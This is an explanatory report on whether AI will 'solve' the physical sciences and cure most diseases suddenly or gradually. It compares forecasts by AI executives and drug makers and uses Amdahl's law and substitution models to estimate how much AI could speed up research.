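# When AI might solve the physical sciences and cure human diseases: sudden threshold or gradual progress

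## What "solved", "cured" and "threshold" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out scientific calculations, propose molecules and materials, and help run experiments. Some AI developers and scientists expect a turning point within years, after which AI will have solved the physical sciences and will be curing most diseases. Others expect gradual progress, at a pace that depends on computer spending, instrument building and clinical trials.

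The physical sciences are physics, chemistry, materials science, astronomy and the earth sciences. Biology and medicine count separately, because a treatment has to work in human bodies whatever the theory behind it.

The two camps often use the same words for different things. In March 2026 Physics World reported a talk in which Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, predicted that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will surpass human intelligence in five years. Smidt (2026), an MIT specialist in machine learning for physics, denies in *Physics Is Different* that AI will "solve" physics at all. Both could be right, because Schwartz's prediction is about what a machine will be able to do, while Smidt's denial is about whether anyone can ever finish a field.

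### Four readings of "solving the physical sciences"

On one reading, a science is solved when people can calculate anything that its known laws imply. Chemistry is the standard example. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac remarked that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were already "completely known", and that the difficulty was that the equations were "much too complicated to be soluble" (quoted in *From digital hype to analogue reality*). The central equation is the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons and nuclei behave. As Smidt notes, physicists can solve it exactly only for hydrogen, and even helium needs an approximation. Brute-force calculation to a chosen accuracy works for slightly larger systems, but the work grows exponentially with the number of atoms. *Multiconfigurational Study on the Contribution of the Nondynamical and Dynamical Correlation Energies* puts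 the realistic limit at the lightest atoms and a few two-atom molecules.

Chemists therefore approximate. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* describes their methods as rungs on a ladder that leads up to a "heaven of chemical accuracy", with each rung requiring more computation. The standard method is density functional theory (DFT), which gives up some accuracy for speed and has known faults. For example, it underestimates band gaps, the energies that determine whether a material conducts electricity. Neural networks trained on DFT results can reproduce them thousands of times faster or more, though Smidt points out that they also inherit DFT's errors. Solving chemistry in this sense would mean reaching the top of the ladder for large molecules with little computation, which would require no new law of nature.

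It would not necessarily bring an explanation either. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the folded shapes of proteins, whose neural networks surpassed decades of human effort without using any explicit formula. Chemists can call that problem solved if they need the shape, but not if they want to know why the chain folds as it does.

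A second reading is that AI answers the open theoretical problems. *The Atlas*, a list kept by the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering, includes an example from maximal supergravity, a quantum theory of gravity with an unusually high degree of symmetry. Physicists calculate the theory's predictions as a series of ever finer corrections, called loops. The open question is how the theory behaves at very high energies at the seventh loop, where an infinite result might appear. A correct calculation would settle that without any experiment.

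For other theoretical problems, it is less clear what would count as a solution. Business Today's *Scientists couldn’t solve these problems for years* reports that the startup Discovered Materials is offering $400,000 for an understanding of superconductivity in cuprates, copper-based materials that carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures. In *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*, its co-founder Advaith Sridhar tells Fernholz that such problems are harder to specify than mathematical ones, which end in a definite yes or no. A program that correctly computed the behaviour of every cuprate would succeed on the first reading but might not give physicists the understanding that the prize is for.

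Completing the fundamental laws is a third and much larger ambition. The usual example is quantum gravity, a single account of gravity and quantum mechanics. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) observes that physicists already have elaborate candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the experimental evidence to pick one. An AI might write down a better candidate, but testing it would require data that nobody has collected yet. General relativity also needed new data. It predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian amount, and astronomers had to observe an eclipse in 1919 to test this. The argument would be weaker if only one consistent theory fit all existing measurements, but nobody has shown that.

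In the last sense, used by engineers, solving the physical sciences means being able to design any desired material or device on demand. A user would ask for a material with certain properties, such as a battery electrolyte that does not burn, and receive a recipe. MeriTalk's *DOE Unveils 26 Priority Challenges to Address With Genesis Mission* reports that the US Department of Energy's programme to use AI across its laboratories aims, among other things, to design advanced materials from performance goals and cut development from years to months. "Any desired material" can only include materials that are possible, and someone would still have to make them.

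These achievements need not arrive together. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) judges it very unlikely that extending the theory of elementary particles would have any technological effect within 30 years. Physicists could therefore find the complete laws without making any new device possible, while engineers used century-old quantum mechanics to design materials at will. However, the essay allows a perhaps small probability of a discovery with enormous consequences, such as physics beyond quantum theory that made much more powerful computers possible.

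### Cure, prevention and management

Claims about disease differ in what happens to the patient and how many diseases they cover. A cure removes a disease so that treatment can stop. Prevention keeps it from arising, and management controls it for as long as treatment continues.

| | One disease | Most diseases | All diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | Hepatitis C: a few weeks of tablets clear the virus | A gene-editing method that repairs most inherited single-gene faults | A remedy for every condition, including infections that have yet to evolve |
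| Prevention | Smallpox: vaccination wiped it out | Drugs and vaccines that head off most heart disease and cancer | Nobody falls ill, even in old age |
| Management | HIV: daily drugs suppress the virus | Most cancers and dementias become conditions that people live with | No disease shortens or spoils a life while treatment continues |

A forecast that AI will "cure most diseases" could refer to any cell in the middle column, and "most" could be measured by the number of diseases or the number of deaths. Medical catalogues list thousands of rare diseases, the majority of them genetic, so a count of diseases gives great weight to conditions that affect few people. Heart and circulatory disease and cancer together cause about half of all deaths worldwide, so by a count of deaths, progress against those two groups would matter more than cures for a thousand rare disorders. A disease can also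 remain widespread after a cure exists. Tablets that cure hepatitis C have existed for over a decade, and tens of millions of people still carry the virus.

### Kinds of threshold

In this debate, a threshold is a short period after which discovery is much faster or much more complete than it would have been on the earlier trend. Gradual progress follows a steady trend in its inputs and has no single turning point. Three events can count as thresholds.

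AI reaches a capability threshold when it does some kind of scientific work as well as the best people, and it can reach that threshold for one kind of work before another. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each about a day's work for a leading researcher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Raju concluded that the test had hit the ceiling of "well-defined calculations that people can do". But Daniel Harlow of MIT says in the same article that most of the work in his corner of physics is "figuring out what to do", and that he is about 95% done by the time there is anything to calculate.

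AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* argues that if many narrow skills each improve gradually and pass through the human range at different times, their combination probably will not improve much faster either. It allows that general AI might behave differently from the board-game programs that much of the argument relies on, for example if its progress comes from better algorithms or more training data, while theirs came from hardware.

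The completion threshold is the point at which a field has no important open questions left. *AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* (2026) dismisses talk of "solving" physics in some number of years as ill-defined, because physics is a process of making new testable predictions and does not stop once it has explained a given observation. It adds that the pocket calculator did not solve mathematics. This is a good objection to the idea of completion, but it does not apply to the more limited claims that AI could calculate what the known laws imply or design materials to order.

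A threshold could also be a jump in the rate of discovery. *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science division, has spoken of doing "the next 25 years of science in the next five years". That is an average speed-up of five times, and it would still leave all the questions that scientists would otherwise have faced after 25 years. The Genesis Mission's official aim is more modest: to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*. A doubling spread evenly over ten years is growth of about 7% a year, which is gradual progress.

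The same events can be a threshold on one measure and gradual on another, and chess shows how. Players' strength has a numerical scale, the Elo rating, and a player who is *d* points weaker than an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the available points. The personal notes in jzhao.xyz's *step changes from steady progress* put the improvement of chess programs at about 50 points a year for 40 years. Take a champion whose rating stays fixed and a program that starts 800 points behind. It scores about 1%. Eight years later it is 400 points behind and scores 9%, after eight more it is level at 50%, and eight years after that it scores 91%. The program gained 400 points in each period, yet to the champion the first eight years looked like nothing and the next sixteen like a rout. (The notes have a grandmaster going from nine wins in ten to nine losses in ten within a decade;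 at a constant 50 points a year the formula gives about fifteen years.)

Chess programs' ratings rose steadily as hardware steadily improved, gaining 30 to 60 points for each doubling of hardware, according to AI Impacts. This gradual improvement took the programs across a capability threshold when they began to beat champions. They overtook the best humans without crossing a completion threshold, which would have required someone to work out how a perfectly played game ends.

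### Questions that reasoning can settle and questions that need measurements

How suddenly an answer can come depends partly on whether the facts needed for it already exist. The University of Michigan's Scientific Challenge Atlas, a public registry that the university is developing with OpenAI and the Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories, sorts problems on this basis. MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* divides them into three regimes:

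- Regime A is "pure reasoning". The answer is latent in existing data and theory, and what is missing is a synthesis that no human had time for, such as an overlooked mechanism, a provable conjecture or a better analysis of old data.
- Regime B is "compute-bound search over a trusted model". Scientists have a validated model that predicts how a given design will behave, and the hard part is to search an enormous number of designs for one that behaves as they want.
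- Regime C is "measurement-limited". Existing data do not determine the answer, or the models are not trustworthy enough, and somebody has to run new experiments, which may be slow and expensive.

MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* includes problems from the first two regimes and excludes those from the third. An earlier version described this as a division between challenges "waiting on the world" and challenges "waiting on the decision". With strong enough AI, an advance on the latter depends only on someone choosing to work on the problem and paying for enough computing.

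A single subject can fall into more than one regime. The seven-loop calculation is in regime A, while the question of which theory of quantum gravity nature follows is in regime C. Materials design is in regime B where DFT is reliable and in regime C where it is not. Testing a prediction against the world can take about a century. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, with instruments whose arms are four kilometres long.

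How much of science lies on each side is disputed. MICDE hypothesizes that "a meaningful fraction" of important unsolved problems need only reasoning and computing. *AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* argues that the bottleneck in physics is mostly large experiments and observation campaigns, not ideas. The Atlas can't yet settle the question because it lists only four problems, all in theoretical physics and none yet in materials or biology. It also excludes any problem without a plausible way to check the answer, so even a full version would cover only the problems that reasoning can solve and whose answers can be checked.

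### Compute and the path of a new drug

The main resource needed for problems in the first two regimes is compute, the amount of calculation, measured in operations or money. Developers use training compute once per model, to build it. The finished model uses inference compute each time it works on a problem, and a user can increase the amount by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies. Each correct answer to Raju's problems cost less than $3 of inference compute on average. By contrast, Schwartz told Understanding AI in October that he had 20 sessions open with 10 to 20 AI agents in each, or about 200 to 400 agents at once. Algorithmic progress, or better methods, reduces the compute needed for the same capability.

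Drug developers rely heavily on measurement, done in stages, because nobody can yet deduce from existing data how a new molecule will act in a sick person.

| Stage | What happens | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | Researchers choose a biological target, find a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in cells and animals | 3 to 6 years |
| Phase 1 trial | Tests mainly safety, often in 20 to 100 people | Several months to about a year |
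| Phase 2 trial | Gives the first evidence of effect, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase 3 trial | Tests the effect in large groups, often 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years |
| Regulatory review | A regulator examines the evidence and decides on approval | 6 months to just over a year |

Including preparation and gaps between stages, the whole path commonly takes 10 to 15 years, and most candidates fail along the way. Some of that time is spent waiting for the endpoint, the outcome researchers measure to decide whether a treatment works. If the endpoint is survival after five years, they must follow patients for five years. Researchers can also use an earlier sign in place of the final outcome. In trials of the human papillomavirus vaccine, they looked for precancerous lesions because cervical cancer can take decades to develop. Proving that a treatment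 cures a disease takes longer than proving that it manages one, because doctors have to stop the treatment and see whether the disease returns. For hepatitis C, they check for the virus twelve weeks after the last tablet, while for many cancers they wait years.

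## What forecasters have predicted, and how the predictions have fared

A drug that enters development at the end of 2026 and takes the usual 10 to 15 years will reach patients between 2036 and 2041. The heads of the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that AI could deal with most or all diseases by about 2036. Predictions for theoretical physics are earlier, some of them before 2030.

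| Speaker | Date | Prediction | What would count as success | Threshold assumed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stéphane Bancel, Moderna | April 2024 | Scientists will "understand most diseases" in three to five years | Explanation, without a cure | None stated | 2027–2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years, once "powerful AI" exists | Faster discovery | Capability threshold, then a jump in rate | 2031–2036 at the earliest |
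| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Curing all diseases is "within reach", "maybe within the next decade or so" | Cure, all diseases | Completion threshold | About 2035 |
| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | Early 2026 | 50% chance that AI mostly replaces theoretical physicists in two to three years | AI does the theorists' work | Capability threshold | 2028–2029 |
| Kevin Weil, OpenAI | February 2026 | 25 years of science in five | Faster discovery | Jump in rate | 2030 |
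| Matthew Schwartz, Harvard | March 2026 | Language models surpass human intelligence in five years | General ability | Capability threshold | 2031 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2026 | Decades of theoretical physics in a couple of years | Answers to open theoretical problems | Jump in rate | About 2028, if the count starts at once |
| Peter Diamandis and Alexander Wissner-Gross | 2026 | Fields solved in sequence | Reliable answers and designs on demand | A completion threshold for each field | 2027, 2031 and 2035 |
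| FirstPrinciples, a non-profit | Undated | An AI physicist able to unify quantum mechanics and general relativity | Complete fundamental laws | Capability threshold | End of 2035 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness become "relics of the past" in under a decade | Cure or prevention, four groups of diseases | Completion threshold for those four | Before November 2036 |
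| Vas Narasimhan, Novartis | 2026 | Average drug development time falls from 12 years to about 8 within a decade | Faster development | None, gradual progress | About 2036 |

In November 2026 Amodei, Hassabis and Altman still ran the companies that they ran when they made these predictions.

### The physical sciences in three to five years

There is no known first-hand statement, with a speaker and conditions attached, of the prediction that AI will solve the physical sciences in "three to five years". The closest wording is about medicine. In April 2024 Bancel, the chief executive of the vaccine maker Moderna, said that AI would probably let scientists understand most diseases in three to five years, according to Semafor's *Moderna CEO says AI will help scientists understand ‘most diseases’*. He added, "If you understand the disease, you will find a way to go fix it." But finding a fix can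 take decades. Linus Pauling and colleagues traced sickle cell disease to an abnormal haemoglobin molecule in 1949, and regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment for it in 2023.

Several forecasts for physics cover similar periods, but only Diamandis and Wissner-Gross say that physics, chemistry and materials science will be solved. Their dates, between 2027 and 2031, are one to five years after they wrote. Kaplan and Schwartz instead predict what AI will be able to do. Weil's forecast is about the average speed of science, and it is conditional. Buntz quotes him as saying that "if we can truly accelerate science", people will have the science of 2050 in 2030. Altman's forecast is narrower and faster, with two decades of progress in theory made in two years. That would be a tenfold speed-up, while Weil hopes for fivefold.

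*Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that Schwartz based the five-year forecast on exponential growth in AI models, using the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a neural network) as a stand-in for intelligence. Schwartz put that growth at roughly ten times a year. This is weak evidence for a date, because a parameter count doesn't show when a model reaches human level, and nobody has shown that ten times as many parameters make a model ten times as good at physics. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity at the same session, disagreed with Schwartz, arguing that asking questions is the essence of physics and remains entirely a human skill. Yet both predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade, so they disagreed mostly about what AI can do now.

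Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and former theoretical physicist, made his forecast to Natalie Wolchover of Quanta Magazine. It combines two events: AI writes papers as good as those of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed, two of the most admired living theorists, and theorists are then out of work. *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, accepts the first for the sake of argument but argues that the second would not follow. Universities hire people who can win grants, and an AI can't apply for one. Some subfields would ban AI papers while others welcomed them, and rich enthusiasts would pay for AI work on topics they had heard of. So AI could cross the capability threshold on Kaplan's schedule while physics departments changed slowly.

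*Advancing scientific discovery with AI*, from FirstPrinciples, an organisation with a staff of 25, offers more a goal than a forecast. It calls unification by the end of 2035 a "moonshot", gives no probability, and explains that FirstPrinciples chose a ten-year horizon to create urgency. The goal is also easier to meet than it sounds, because it asks for a system "capable of developing" a new framework. An AI could meet it in 2035 by adding one more untested candidate to those that physicists already have.

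### The solution wavefront

Diamandis, who co-founded the XPrize competitions, and Wissner-Gross, a physicist and investor, have written the fullest account of how whole fields might be solved in quick succession. They announced their book in Wissner-Gross's newsletter, in The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*. It describes a "solution wavefront" that moves from the fields that need only information to those that need physical work:

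- In 2026 and 2027 AI solves mathematics, code and physics.
- From 2028 to 2031 it solves chemistry, materials science and biology. Biology depends on a "Virtual Cell", a simulation good enough to turn the human body into "a software problem".
- From 2032 to 2035 it solves energy, climate, food and infrastructure.

They grade each field from L0, where nobody agrees on the rules, to L5, or "solved", where the service is as boring and reliable as tap water. This is close to the engineer's meaning of solving a science. A field at L5 could still have plenty of open questions, as hydrology does even though the taps work.

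A field moves up the scale by repeating the same steps. Somebody first sets up what the authors call a "Targeting System", a test that measures progress towards a goal, is hard to cheat and carries a payment for whoever passes it. Investors then buy computing power until AI systems pass. Work that used to need scarce experts becomes a cheap routine service, and the profits fund work on the next target. RDCO, a consultancy, lists in its notes on the relevant chapter what people have to build beforehand: blinded tests, pools of shared data, robotic equipment that software can control, and data centres with their own power. For materials, the authors propose tracking "Time-to-Property", the time from a digital design to a physical sample with the desired properties.

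Each field would therefore have its own threshold, but the thresholds would be spread over ten years. Average progress across all the sciences could then look fairly steady, even if every field changed suddenly.

The weakest part of the schedule is its placement of physics. The newsletter groups physics with mathematics and code as a field of pure information, for which AI will provide "formal verification", meaning machine-checked proof. Such a proof can show that a result follows from a theory, but not that the theory describes nature. The placement also seems to vary between accounts. RDCO's notes on the chapter list only mathematics and computer science in the first phase. In The Innermost Loop's *Physical Superintelligence*, Wissner-Gross puts physics after mathematics and code and calls it the foundation for everything that follows, including chemistry, materials science and biology.

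That is doubtful for chemistry, where the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to apply known laws. Wissner-Gross includes applied physics in the claim, and advances there could still help chemists, for instance through better instruments. But then progress in chemistry would depend on building those instruments, which is slower than reasoning.

The schedule would also be hard to prove wrong, because the authors could blame institutions if chemistry remained unsolved in 2031. They describe a "Muddle Path", on which bureaucracy and advertising absorb the benefits of AI, and a "Dark Path", on which an accident freezes progress. They think society has about 18 months to choose the better path.

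### Amodei's moving clock

Over two years, Amodei has changed the starting point of his predictions about disease, although they still sound like the same claim. In October 2024 he argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the medical results would take 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he summarised as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the medical results would come 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036.

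By February 2026 Amodei thought that the country of geniuses was still a few years away, according to Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. If it arrives in 2028, the essay's rule gives 2033 to 2038. But in a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in "less than a decade", counting from the present. That makes 2036 the latest date in his forecast, as it was in the aggressive scenario of 2024. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reports that he also made a wider promise of an "age of miracles", on the condition that "we do this right".

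The goal has also become broader. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay had different goals for the four conditions. For cancer, it predicted the elimination of most cases, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). The phrase "relics of the past" suggests that all four will be eradicated, as smallpox was.

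Journalists have stretched some of these claims further. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said it was "not at all crazy" that people might double the human lifespan with 100 years of work in biology, and that AI could fit 100 years of progress into five or ten. Observer's full headline turned this into a doubling in five years. In September 2026, Amodei posted a forecast of five to ten years on X. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) refers to most "major" diseases in its headline, but the summary beneath says that AI could "help cure most diseases", which covers a very different number of diseases.

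Hassabis was more careful than the retellings suggest. According to Hindustan Times' *AI could end all diseases in the next 10 years*, he told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that designing one drug takes ten years on average and that AI might cut this to months or weeks. He then said that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases with the help of AI", and gave a ten-year timeline for that goal only when the interviewer pressed him. NDTV later reported this as compressing "a decade of drug discovery into weeks". Even if Hassabis is right about design times, a drug designed in a week would still need clinical trials.

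### What larger groups expect

Surveys have the advantage of fixed wording and many respondents. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the survey asked the same about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is a set of tasks, but the change of wording moved the answer by 69 years, so the precise dates deserve little trust.

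In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of more than 300 experts to weigh slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI shortens years of research to days or weeks and develops new cancer cures independently. On average, the experts gave the slow scenario a weight of about 28% and the rapid one about 23%, a minority share but a large one for something only five years off.

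Neither survey included a question about when AI would solve physics or cure most diseases. Both came before the mathematical results of 2026, so the same experts might well give earlier dates now.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2025 Altman predicted that AI would make small scientific discoveries in 2026, and it has. In January, according to Buntz, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 helped solve several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In biology, Mion reports that Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. Anthropic says Claude also helped its laboratory obtain the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle, a large hollow protein shell, from prokaryotic cells (the simple kind that bacteria have). Altman's prediction fairly described the biological results but greatly understated what AI would do in mathematics.

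Other forecasters also underestimated the pace in mathematics, even though they extended existing trends in straight lines, a method many people would have considered bold. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Yafah Edelman said she "would not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, within five years. Her colleague Jaime Sevilla thought the most likely outcome by the end of the decade was that AI would do the bulk of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with mathematicians guiding it. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about four years before the end of Edelman's five-year window.

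Edelman did give a reason that has held up well. She expected AI to be particularly good in fields where one person thinks very hard, answers can be checked, and nobody needs to interact much with the world. Even in such fields, though, the order of events has been hard to guess. The physicist who writes 4gravitons did not expect OpenAI to take on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, straight after another of the Millennium Prize problems. The physicist's doubt came from how messy the research area looked, with disputes about what would even count as a solution, rather than from the problem's apparent difficulty. This is some evidence against Diamandis and Wissner-Gross's view that fields are climbing their ladder on a predictable schedule.

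*Solve Everything* deserves some credit for mathematics, which it placed first. Its prologue imagines a 2026 in which "Solved Math" is a utility and a proof costs cents. Famous problems were solved that year, but mathematics still has open questions, and the forecast that AI would solve physics by the end of 2027 has a year left. According to 21stcentech's *What Peter Diamandis Meant When He Said AI Will Solve Everything*, Diamandis has also predicted that AI will solve mathematics "within the next year", with physics, chemistry and biology to follow.

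Amodei's forecasts have fared less well so far. In January 2025 he guessed that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than all humans at almost all things". That forecast also has another year to run. In July 2026 Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around science. This doesn't refute his 2024 essay, because its forecast period begins when powerful AI arrives, and on Amodei's account that had not yet happened. But the essay's forecast can't fail until people agree on a starting date. Amodei estimates in the essay that biologists make about one major discovery a year of the kind that opens up a whole field, such as the gene-editing tool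 CRISPR, and he expects powerful AI to raise that to ten or more. An increase that large would be easy to notice, so it offers a rough way to check the forecast.

In January 2025, Hassabis hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he also runs, would have a drug in trials by the end of that year. He has since said it would do so by the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *AI’s billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans*. In late November 2026 the company had yet to test a medicine in humans, Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports. A delay of about a year in starting a first trial is ordinary for a drug company, but it matters here because a forecast of curing all diseases by 2035 leaves little time for delays.

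The mathematical forecasts came true early, while the medical forecast with a firm date is running late. That fits the distinction between problems that need only reasoning and problems that need measurement, but there are only a handful of cases, and most of the forecasts were worded too loosely to score. The usual method is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. "Would not be that surprised" can't be scored this way because it gives no probability. Kaplan gave a probability of 50%, but a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so we will learn little about his forecasting skill even if the outcome in 2029 is clear.

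### The drug makers' reply

A technology leader told Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, that AI would cure 90% of human disease in the next seven years. Leiden called the claim "complete BS," according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. NDTV places the remark beside Amodei's investor video as if it were a reply, but Leiden made it earlier and about someone else's claim.

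Leiden's evidence is that Vertex used about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 drug compounds and none of them produced a working drug, according to Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. Leiden still values AI as a scientist's co-pilot, but newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;* reports him saying that it doesn't work on its own and that companies claiming otherwise are not telling the truth.

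This is good evidence against companies' claims that they can already turn a data set into a medicine, but weaker evidence about 2036. Leiden gave no comparison with human teams working on the same compounds, and most human drug projects fail too. The trial also couldn't test Amodei's prediction, which is about a kind of system nobody has yet. His essay explicitly rejects the idea of AI as a tool for analysing data, and describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has robots or people carry them out.

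Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, made an objection that would apply even to a virtual biologist. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic quotes Ricks calling Amodei's prediction "amazing" but "not likely", because biology is still largely unmapped and proving that a drug works in randomised human trials takes the longest. Kalinic also cites an X user's calculation that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years to go from first human test to US approval. At that speed, a drug that entered trials on the day of Amodei's video would be approved in 2040, four years after his deadline. Amodei's forecast therefore requires much faster trials as well as better drug candidates.

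Narasimhan is an optimist inside the industry. He runs Novartis, a partner of Isomorphic, and sits on Anthropic's board, so he has reasons to promote AI. He expects drugs to arrive about four years sooner, and he hopes that the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval will rise from 8% to 12%. This would be a large improvement for patients, but it is much less than Amodei's tenfold acceleration.

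Both sides have money at stake. Amodei made the November prediction in a pitch to investors for a share offering expected to be worth roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. In August he had written on X that the promise of an AI cure for cancer was more of a cliché than an inspiration, and that most people found it deceptive. Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November. Wissner-Gross is founder and chief scientist of the company Physical Superintelligence, and discloses a board seat and a financial interest in it. Schwartz has been a guest author on Anthropic's website. The drug makers are defending their business against companies they worry will become competitors, and several buy AI services while playing down what AI can do. AstraZeneca, whose chief executive Pascal Soriot called talk of AI curing cancer "maybe a little bit of a jump", is paying the AI company Insitro $40 million up front and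 could pay about $1.46 billion more.

The forecasters' expertise is a better guide to their reliability than their motives are. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, so both know the science, and people who build AI have been more accurate than most about what it can work out by reasoning. Neither has yet taken a new drug through to approval. Leiden, Ricks and Narasimhan run companies that do so regularly, so their estimates of how long it takes deserve more weight.

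## Models in which discovery speeds up smoothly or suddenly

Amodei and the drug makers disagree partly about arithmetic: how much faster a long process becomes when AI makes one part of it very fast. Computer engineers have had a formula for this since 1967, Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

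Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, five for discovery and laboratory work and seven for trials and regulatory review. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, five years shrink to 18 days. The drug still takes 7.05 years, so the whole process is only 1.7 times faster, and speeding up the first part further could save at most those 18 days. Halving the other seven years as well brings the total to 3.55 years, 3.4 times faster than the original 12.

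On these numbers, the time could fall from 12 years to about 8, as Narasimhan forecasts, without any change to trials. A tenfold acceleration would cut the whole path to about 14 months. Amodei argues that a drug could take about a year from start to finish, and points to the Covid mRNA vaccines, which took nine months. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. Drugs with large effects can be tested in smaller trials, but this saves much less time when the disease takes years to appear, as in a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's.

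The formula treats a job as a fixed series of stages, which real work rarely is. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of an AI that writes circuit descriptions 20 times faster. If writing them takes a fifth of the time, the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster. But the same AI may also help with debugging and verification, which raises *f*. The stages also affect one another. A better molecule is less likely to fail in trials, so the company has to start again less often, and the formula does not count the time saved.

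Amdahl's law also describes how long one project takes, not how many projects finish. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares it with Gustafson's law (1988), which holds that extra processors are useful because they do more work in the same time. A drug industry with ten times as many good molecules could run ten times as many trials in parallel, if it could find the patients and the money. Approvals would change little for seven years and then rise tenfold. People watching only approvals would not see this delayed threshold coming. Amodei relies on the same distinction between the length of a project and the number of projects when he says he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

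### Thinking and experiment as complements

Amdahl's law is about time, whereas economists more often study how much output a given mix of inputs produces and how easily one input can replace another. They measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either limits total output.

Let *C* be the amount of thinking that goes into a science and *E* the amount of experiment, with both set to 1 today. If they have equal weight and σ is one half, then

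output = 2 / (1/*C* + 1/*E*)

In this model, doubling the amount of thinking without doing more experiments raises the rate of discovery by a third. Ten times as much thinking raises it to 1.82 times the original rate, and even unlimited thinking from AI would only double it.

That conclusion depends heavily on σ. The general formula is ((*C*^ρ + *E*^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, and at σ = 1 it becomes the square root of *C* × *E*. With the number of experiments unchanged, it gives these outputs:

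| Elasticity σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

People who expect AI to transform laboratory science and people who expect it to help a little could therefore agree about AI and disagree only about σ. The assumption that σ is one fixed number is weak. σ probably differs between fields and changes as methods improve, because thinking can replace some experiments.

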